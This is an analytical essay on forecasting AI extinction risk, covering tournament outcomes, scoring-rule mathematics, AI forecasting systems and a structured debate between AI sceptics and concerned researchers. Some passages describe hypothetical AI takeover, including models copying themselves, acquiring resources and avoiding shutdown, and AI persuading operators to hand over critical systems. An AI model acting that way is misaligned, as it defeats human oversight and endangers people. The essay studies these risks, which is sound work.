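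Participants also described careless answers and thin discussion. One said that a single forecast about pandemics took him about 90 minutes, and that he lost motivation as the months went on. Karger concedes that some exchanges resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing", and says he would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. But he points out that critics can always say a study's participants should have thought for longer, and that these participants thought for longer than those in earlier studies. A later debate gave a smaller group of AI sceptics and worriers far more time, but their views moved hardly any closer.

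The payments are a weaker part of the design. They rewarded short-run accuracy, persuasiveness as judged by teammates, and skill at predicting other people. None rewarded a correct belief about extinction, and perhaps no payment could. The bonuses may have made the 38 graded forecasts more careful than the estimates for 2100, which would be a further reason not to expect a correlation between the two.

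### What the 2030 questions could add

The next large group of questions has a deadline of 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. The institute will then be able to check whether people who were accurate over two years were also accurate over eight. That would be direct evidence about whether accuracy carries over from the near future to a more distant one, though not from ordinary questions to unprecedented ones.

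Some of the questions cannot show which group forecasts better. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so the actual number will not favor either. The absence of disaster will reveal even less. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, but someone who thought it a hundred times more likely would still have seen a 99% chance of avoiding one.

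A more useful question is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. An undecided reader's confidence in the experts' view of AI progress should rise from 50% to 90% if he does, but fall only to 48% if he doesn't.

Other questions due in 2030 ask for the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. These bear more directly on the groups' disagreement than test scores do, because they measure how much AI is changing the world. AI specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2 to 3%. Such growth would favour the specialists by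 about ten to one, whenever it came. An ordinary economy in 2030 would be little evidence against them, because their forecast runs to 2100.

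## Whether accuracy on ordinary questions can vouch for extinction probabilities

In the tournament, superforecasters' and AI specialists' estimates of the probability of extinction by AI differed by a factor of eight, and the 38 outcomes gave no reason to prefer either group's figure. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who deny that AI extinction has a usable reference class, think that more outcomes would not have helped. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody can derive such a probability from evidence or measure who is good at guessing it.

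The complaint came up again in October 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, named after the slang for such estimates, Harford (2026) mockingly suggested that anyone with too many considerations to keep in their head "just make up a number".

### Where a probability could come from

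People have tried using animal extinctions, transformations like the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel, and he is unsure only which bust contains it. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far less reliable than the physics of asteroid impacts, and the estimate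 doesn't address whether people could control such a system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two leading approaches and draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list unresolved problems. The field still has no agreed theory from which to calculate a probability.

That leaves personal judgment. Participants in the tournament wrote that an AI might take over critical systems by persuading their operators, or cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or leave people alone and look for resources in space. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's. They also suspect that forecasters share an upward bias, which averaging can't remove. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry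 about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

They leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because the people asking for restrictions rely on high estimates and so carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to justify a law, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

For a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, a 1% chance means 8 million expected deaths and a 0.01% chance means 80,000. A government would therefore want to know which forecasters can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

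### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster systematically overestimates small risks, an error they call "simply empirically undetectable". Two forecasters, F and G, answer separate sets of yes-or-no questions, and the true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor say each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of the better average score.

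A footnote outlines the calculation. Let ε be G's lowest forecast, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which is one question in a hundred, and even on those G does only slightly worse. Averaged over all the questions, F's lead per question is

logarithmic score: ε²/4 = 0.000025

Brier score: ε³/3 = 0.00000033

Luck easily hides a lead this small. Even someone who correctly says 70% scores well if the event happens and badly if it doesn't. Statisticians measure such luck by the variance, which for F's score on a single question is 0.25 under the logarithmic rule and about 0.039 under the Brier rule. (The footnote uses a rough 0.1 for both.) F has a 95% chance of leading when the number of questions is

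N = 2 × variance × (1.645 / lead)²

The 2 appears because luck affects F and G separately. The 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95% of results fall no more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average.

The formula gives about 2 billion questions for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted only orders of magnitude, so they kept the powers of ε (1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶) and dropped the constants. With the constants restored, F needs about twenty times as many questions under the logarithmic score and about twice as many under the Brier score, so the argument is stronger than they claimed under their own design.

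### Giving both forecasters the same questions

The enormous figures come mostly from the decision to give F and G separate questions. When two students sit different exams, the one with easier questions may get the better mark. If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical answers 99% of the time, and on those questions their luck is identical too. Only the remaining 1% can separate them. The variance of the difference between their scores falls to about ε²/4 under the logarithmic rule and ε⁴/3 under the Brier rule, so the number of questions becomes

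logarithmic score: N = 4 × (1.645/ε)², or about 108,000

Brier score: N = 3 × (1.645/ε)², or about 81,000

| Design | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, as published | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Separate questions, constants restored | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, counting only those with a true probability below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

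An organiser who asks only about rare events could skip the other 99% of questions, which leaves the approximate figures in the last row. Among 1,100 questions with an average probability of 0.5%, only five or six events would happen, and one more or one fewer could change the result.

Researchers can detect a habit of overestimating small risks if they give everyone the same questions and include enough rare events. They need fewer questions when the forecaster's floor, the lowest probability he or she ever gives, is higher. For a floor of 3%, which was the AI specialists' estimate for extinction in the tournament, they would need about 360 questions about events rarer than that. For a floor of 0.1% they would need about 11,000, and for one in a million about 11 million, which nobody could assemble.

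The calculation also requires the events to be independent, and rare events often aren't. One financial crash could cause fifty unlikely events that were treated as separate to happen in the same week. And when risks are fat-tailed, we can learn little about the worst events by counting how many occur.

Even when forecasters all answer the same questions, ranking them by their average score doesn't reliably show who overestimates rare events. F is perfect in this example, unlike any real forecaster. If F misjudged every ordinary question by 0.06 of a percentage point, F's Brier score would worsen by as much as G's does because of the floor. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that someone can have an excellent overall record and still overestimate rare events many times over. An organiser has to grade the rare events separately to detect this.

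A better design also does not show that skill carries over from one subject to another. Even if a thousand questions about floods, coups and bank failures established that events a forecaster rates at 0.5% happen about 0.5% of the time, the same person's 0.5% for extinction by AI could still be wrong, because the forecaster may know how often banks fail and have no comparable knowledge of AI.

### Small steady losses and one large one

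Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasting records are insensitive to overestimates of rare events but extremely sensitive to underestimates. Under the logarithmic score, someone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. The table shows the penalties for an event with a true probability of 0.1%.

| Forecast | Penalty if it doesn't happen | Penalty if it happens | Average penalty |
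|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 4.6 | 0.0146 |
| 0.1% (the truth) | 0.0010 | 6.9 | 0.0079 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.0093 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Among forecasts above zero, however, one that is ten times too high loses 0.0067 points more on average than the true probability would, while one that is ten times too low loses only 0.0014 more. The two errors look so different because the losses come at different times. Someone who overestimates loses about a hundredth of a point nearly every time, which is hard to notice among ordinary questions where people win and lose half a point or more. Someone who underestimates loses almost nothing until the event happens, and then loses a lot at once.

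A short record can therefore mislead in either direction. In a set of 100 such questions, there is a 90% chance that no event happens, in which case a forecaster who said zero every time gets the best score. If one event does happen, that forecaster receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Under the Brier score, the penalty for that question is 1, only slightly worse than the 0.98 for a forecaster who said 1%.

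Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the average of the range, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote. They therefore go too far when they infer that such a forecaster should rationally report something near the top of the range. A forecaster who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should say 0.505%. This isn't inflated, though it is higher than a middling guess of 0.1%, because about one in 200 risks that fit that description would happen.

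If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to apply the large penalty for having given extinction too low a probability. If people are still around in 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction by then a 10% chance will score slightly worse than one who gave it zero. A forecaster who cared only about their score would therefore lean towards the low answer.

### Why people keep giving numbers

Defenders of extinction probabilities reply that people state beliefs about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that without numbers it is harder to see how much they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may mean 1% and 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called her view optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times higher than the figure they would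 call optimistic, which puts their threshold near 0.015%. That figure is a threshold for a label, not an estimate of the risk, but it is more informative than their statement that governments shouldn't treat the risk as urgent.

Stating probabilities in advance also limits what each side can later claim to have learned. Suppose a worried person gives extinction by AI a 10% chance, and an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out a national power grid an 80% chance. If the attack happens, they can't consistently raise their estimate of extinction above 12.5% (0.10/0.80), because they already expected the attack. A sceptic who gave extinction 0.01% and the attack 1% could consistently go as high as 1%, a hundredfold increase, because they had thought the attack very unlikely.

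A third reply is that people who decline to give a probability still have to judge how large the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the uncertainty is as deep as they say, and whether good policies shouldn't also work if the risk is high. An official who rejects a cheap precaution is also acting as if the risk is tiny or the precaution wouldn't work.

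The replies show that numbers help people argue, and that doing nothing also needs a justification. They don't answer the main criticism, that an unexplained number is a poor basis for a law. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise. They praise a well-known statement on AI risk from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety for being blunt and using no numbers, though they strongly disagree with it.

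Another reader pointed out a difficulty for both sides. Two people who both put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% may have assumed very different amounts of effort to prevent it. An analyst can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, then use that estimate to work out what deflection would be worth. Nobody can do the same for AI, because AI wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies work on keeping their systems under control anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions.

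Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results and economic effects, and agree that success with those is evidence of future success. They add that anyone who trusts the tournament's extinction figures at all should trust the superforecasters' over the AI experts', because trained generalists usually forecast better than specialists. But the experts' forecasts of AI progress turned out better than the superforecasters' in the tournament, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less.

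### AI forecasters catch up with people

In 2026, AI systems began to forecast about as well as the best people, which changed the question of whose record to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions come from data series, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models.

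Failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists, and the institute listed several cautions. The results fit parity better than superiority, and they could shift as more questions resolve. The superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* made the same point more sharply, objecting that AI systems keep improving while being compared with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

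Metaculus avoids this problem by comparing AI systems with people who answer at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out luck. The margin had been 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) thinks they are close.

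On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the current market price. According to Dominus (2026), none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten that price, and Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Part of the skill that AI systems and superforecasters share may therefore be knowing when to stay near the market price, and forecasters have no such price to use when estimating the probability of extinction.

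In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers how this skill might weaken on other kinds of question. When the institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, and the experts he spoke to thought they were still behind top superforecasters. AI progress is also hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year, but AI solved one in September.

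### The dashboard of AI forecasts

In September the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, a public dashboard on which AI models estimate the risk of catastrophe. It launched with four models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The models forecast every week, and the headline figure is the median of their four answers.

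The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June, it asked the panel nearly the same question. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe almost as the tournament does, as more than 10% of people dying within five years, and asks about catastrophes that AI directly causes. AIRO asks about events that kill at least 10% of the world's population with AI as the immediate cause. The table compares the models' median forecasts with the expert panel's.

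| AI-caused catastrophe by the end of | AI models, 10 September | Experts, May–June | Experts, if AI progress is slow | Experts, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

The models' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times the experts' overall figures, but only slightly above the experts' figures for a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. Much of the gap may therefore reflect faster expected progress rather than greater expected harm from powerful AI. The models also had access to three more months of news. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the models' estimate was 19% and the experts' was 10%.

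The four models' estimates for 2050 varied more than the headline figure suggests, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Reaching the end of 2030 without an AI catastrophe won't show whether the models or the experts are right, since the models gave that outcome a 99.53% chance and the experts gave it 99.7%.

The institute's practical reasons for using AI are that models can answer hundreds of questions without tiring and that their forecasts can be updated almost as events happen. Its main reason for trusting the results is the parity on ForecastBench, which it says gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be the best available. It calls automated forecasts a promising supplement to asking people and describes its forecasts of how policies would change the risk as preliminary.

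Even that modest claim depends on a forecasting record set mostly by other systems. In July the institute named submissions from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as level with superforecasters, but AIRO used none of those submissions. It picks its models by their scores on an index of general capability, not by forecasting accuracy. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems, so they may soon match top forecasters too, but they did not yet have that record in September.

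AIRO also relies on a kind of question that has been hard for AI systems. Each model predicts the capability index six months ahead, then estimates the risk if the index turns out high or low. Assuming an index value that the models gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. The forecast of the March 2027 index can be checked, but the adjustment to the risk estimate, which combines a conditional forecast with a forecast of AI progress, can't.

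It's also unclear whether the models estimate the risk themselves or repeat what people have written about it. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put a question from a survey of AI researchers to 241 language models. Their median answer was a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, which include published polls, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The question set no date and counted outcomes in which nobody dies, so the 10% isn't comparable with AIRO's figures. Kauk's models also had no web access, whereas AIRO's do research. But research on this subject turns up the same published estimates, so a model's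 forecast that agrees with the experts may not be independent of them.

The expert panel produced one forecast that events could test fairly soon. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters also said that, if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031, which implies an overall probability of roughly 16% to 18% by that date. Because the two groups agree, the outcome won't show which is more accurate. It would be more relevant to the dispute with people who think AI isn't dangerous at all, though such an event would still be far smaller than a catastrophe that kills 800 million.

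AI forecasters could help more with the problem that F and G illustrate. An AI system can answer thousands of questions about rare events, and researchers could count how many of those events happen. More outcomes are also becoming available. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some of the most consequential areas.

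Researchers can go further in a simulated world. Alexander reports that the institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it to measure how much that decision mattered. With enough replays, they could also measure the true probability of a rare collapse from a given position, and see whether a forecaster who says 0.5% should have said 0.05%. Real history can't be replayed, however, and a forecaster who passed the test would have shown skill only at a game with written rules.

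## The structured debate between AI sceptics and the AI-concerned

Critics of the 2022 tournament thought its participants had barely changed their views because the discussion was thin and many superforecasters knew little about AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested that explanation by giving a smaller group more time, more supervision and a single subject. It also asked the group to look for cruxes (questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main dispute), preferably ones that events would answer by 2030.

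The debate was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly, then say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024) that two months of this barely narrowed the disagreement between the two groups. The participants' forecasts implied that events before 2030 would not narrow it much either.

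### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The organisers picked them because they had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected each to give a figure above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended the first candidates, and the organisers then searched more widely.

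The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's position. Over the eight weeks the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

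The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
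| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so the figures don't clearly show that the debate worried them. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six were reacting to the news. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one had come to think that AI might take over without destroying humanity, and one gave no reason.

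Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. Most participants were satisfied with their opponents, but some still felt misunderstood. A person can also summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

This method has had somewhat better results in academic disputes. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed researchers who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34% of the answers described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% described it as complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory.

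*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains Robert Aumann's proof that rational people who started from the same beliefs cannot disagree about a probability if their current views and their rationality are common knowledge among them. The 22 participants could still disagree because they had started from different beliefs. They knew roughly what the others thought, but reading comments for eight weeks gave them little new evidence about AI.

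### Measuring how much a question matters

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them, then spent about an hour on each of four questions, some of which were fuller versions of earlier ones. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each person's forecasts implied if the event did not happen.

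Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, her estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighting each result by its probability gives back the figure she started with:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

A forecaster with consistent beliefs can't expect her estimate to change on average when the crux resolves, even if she knows she will probably become slightly more worried. If she expected it to average 20% afterwards, she would already have reason to say 20% today.

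The value of a crux therefore lies in the size of the possible changes, whatever their direction. Rosenberg and colleagues measured it with the logarithmic score. At 25%, her expected penalty on the main question is

0.25 × −ln(0.25) + 0.75 × −ln(0.75) = 0.562

Once she knows how the crux turned out, her expected penalty falls to 0.533. Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would reduce it to zero, so the crux provides about 5% of the improvement she would get from knowing that. This is typical of the best question each person found, for which the median was 5.3% among the concerned participants and 9.5% among the sceptics.

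The sceptics' higher percentage is a share of a much smaller uncertainty. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Confident sceptics and confident pessimists must both expect most evidence to change their estimates very little.

### The best shared crux

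A question can matter a great deal to two people without reducing their disagreement, so the researchers also measured how much each crux would reduce the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant, for all 121 possible pairs.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, this question was the most effective crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, while no other question was the most effective for more than seven.

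One pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, shows how the calculation works.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the METR finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if METR makes the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combined the two estimates of the finding's probability into a single figure of about 22%. Weighting the last two gaps by that figure gives an average gap of about 21.7 points, so Blake and Yael can expect to end up one point closer. On the logarithmic measure the researchers preferred, the crux, which was the best shared question the project found, removes 5.35% of their disagreement. Blake and Yael are the median pair on that measure, and their figure is the study's central result.

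Even that small gain assumes a compromise between their two probabilities for the finding. If Yael is right that it has a 31.5% chance, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because her forecast should not change on average and Blake's hardly changes at all. If Blake's 15% is right, the gap shrinks to about 20.9. So the crux narrows the gap on average only to the extent that Yael has overestimated the chance of the finding. The two camps typically converge when 2030 comes without the finding and the concerned participants become slightly less concerned.

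An outside observer could learn more than the participants expect to. The median concerned participant gave the METR finding a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. A reader who was undecided between the two groups' views of near-term AI should therefore move from 50% to 96% in favour of the concerned group if METR reports the finding, but only to 43% if it does not. Even after the finding, that reader would not know whether AI was likely to destroy humanity, since the median sceptic would still put the risk at only 1%.

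The finding might also be hard to recognise. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that one of the listed conditions would be much harder to meet than the others for models built to run on specialised hardware, because meeting it would take a human team of engineers. Some concerned participants thought the finding would be good news, because it would mean that testers had caught the danger in time and might push governments to act.

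### Questions that mattered to only one side

The table shows each group's median answers to some of the other questions. Because each figure is a separate median, the estimates in a row do not average exactly to the group's starting point.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
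| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters' median risk estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.1% |

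Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A superforecaster might, without simply deferring to other superforecasters, reason that if they became worried, they must have seen something convincing. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the safety researchers said the answer would not change their view at all. Learning the answer would also push the groups further apart on average, because the researchers will most likely not halve their estimates, in which case the concerned participants would become more worried and the sceptics would stay where they are.

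Apart from this interest in their peers, the concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and visible misbehaviour by AI. Many sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, so they would learn something if a technology capable of it appeared. They would not learn anything from a theoretical solution to alignment, because they had never accepted the theoretical problem.

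Some popular talking points had no informational value for the median member of either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030, whether AI would write successful apps and academic articles by itself, and whether the US government would require companies to test AI before releasing it. Participants also disagreed about how economic growth of more than 15% in a single year by 2070 would affect the risk. Ten said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as proof that people can control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

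### Two questions that 2026 bears on

Most of the questions run until 2030, but one seems to have been answered early. That question was whether AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Problem or another famous open problem in mathematics, and AI solved a Millennium Problem in September 2026. Under the rules, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy makes the formal decision.

The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the result favours the sceptics as forecasters by two to one. That advantage is slight and rests on ten-minute answers to a single question, but it runs against the assumption that people who worry about AI expect faster progress on everything. The result is almost no evidence about the danger itself. The median sceptic had put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not. The median concerned participant had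 put it at 20% if AI solved one and about 24% if it did not, and so would have become slightly less worried.

Another question was whether an AI system would forecast more accurately in 2030 than the median of ten superforecasters. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. It now looks much more likely than either group thought, because AI systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters on one test by July 2026. A positive answer would favour the concerned group by 1.7 to one, nearly offsetting the sceptics' success on mathematics. But it would barely affect the main dispute, since the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 26% if AI outperformed the superforecasters and 21% if it did not.

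### What did divide them

Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

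The sceptics expected a long delay because some important tasks would still need people, robots would improve more slowly than software, and societies take time to adopt new technology. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% among the concerned. But the question about displacement was vague. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it covered people who defer to AI advisers that serve their interests, or who gradually turn into AIs themselves. Part of the 405-year gap may exist because forecasters interpreted the question differently.

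The two sides also differed on how far to trust a long chain of reasoning. A concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, explained that both sides multiply probabilities, but of different events. Sceptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five, each with a 30% chance, the risk is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Concerned people list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If there are five, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the risk is 67%.

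Both groups' multiplications are valid, but the sceptics assume that any one safeguard is enough to save humanity, while the concerned group assumes that any one failure is enough to end it. Evidence on how often one safeguard makes up for another's failure would help decide between these assumptions, but none of the project's questions covered this directly.

The two sides also disagreed about what normally happens. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would suddenly disappear, when the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought it extraordinary to claim that humanity would survive beside something more intelligent, since the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. This is the reference class problem again, and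 no event before 2030 will show which comparison is right.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider set of harms from AI over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Chance that at least one of these happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
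|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concludes from this that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. That is correct, but the two groups' estimates were close because the question covered a wider set of harms as well as a longer period. The concerned group's final estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms by the same date, it was less than five times as high. Extending the period to a thousand years reduced the ratio to 1.3.

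The groups were also partly worried about different things. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that by 2100 people would misuse AI in a way that makes life much worse, twice the concerned group's figure. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that an AI would deliberately wipe out humanity, compared with the sceptics' 0.02%. People who give similar probabilities, such as 30% and 40%, may therefore want governments to guard against different disasters.

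Several sceptics nevertheless considered their own estimates alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If a government agrees, much of the disagreement between these groups doesn't affect what it should do.

### How much weight the 5% can bear

With 11 people on each side, one or two unusual participants can change a median. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the original participants. Only a few questions, such as the one about safety researchers changing their minds, consistently ranked high.

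The organisers also chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. Someone who puts the risk at 3% might find near-term evidence more useful than either camp did, but hardly any such people took part. The funder's staff helped choose the participants on one side and would also judge some of the outcomes, which gives sceptics a reason to want other judges.

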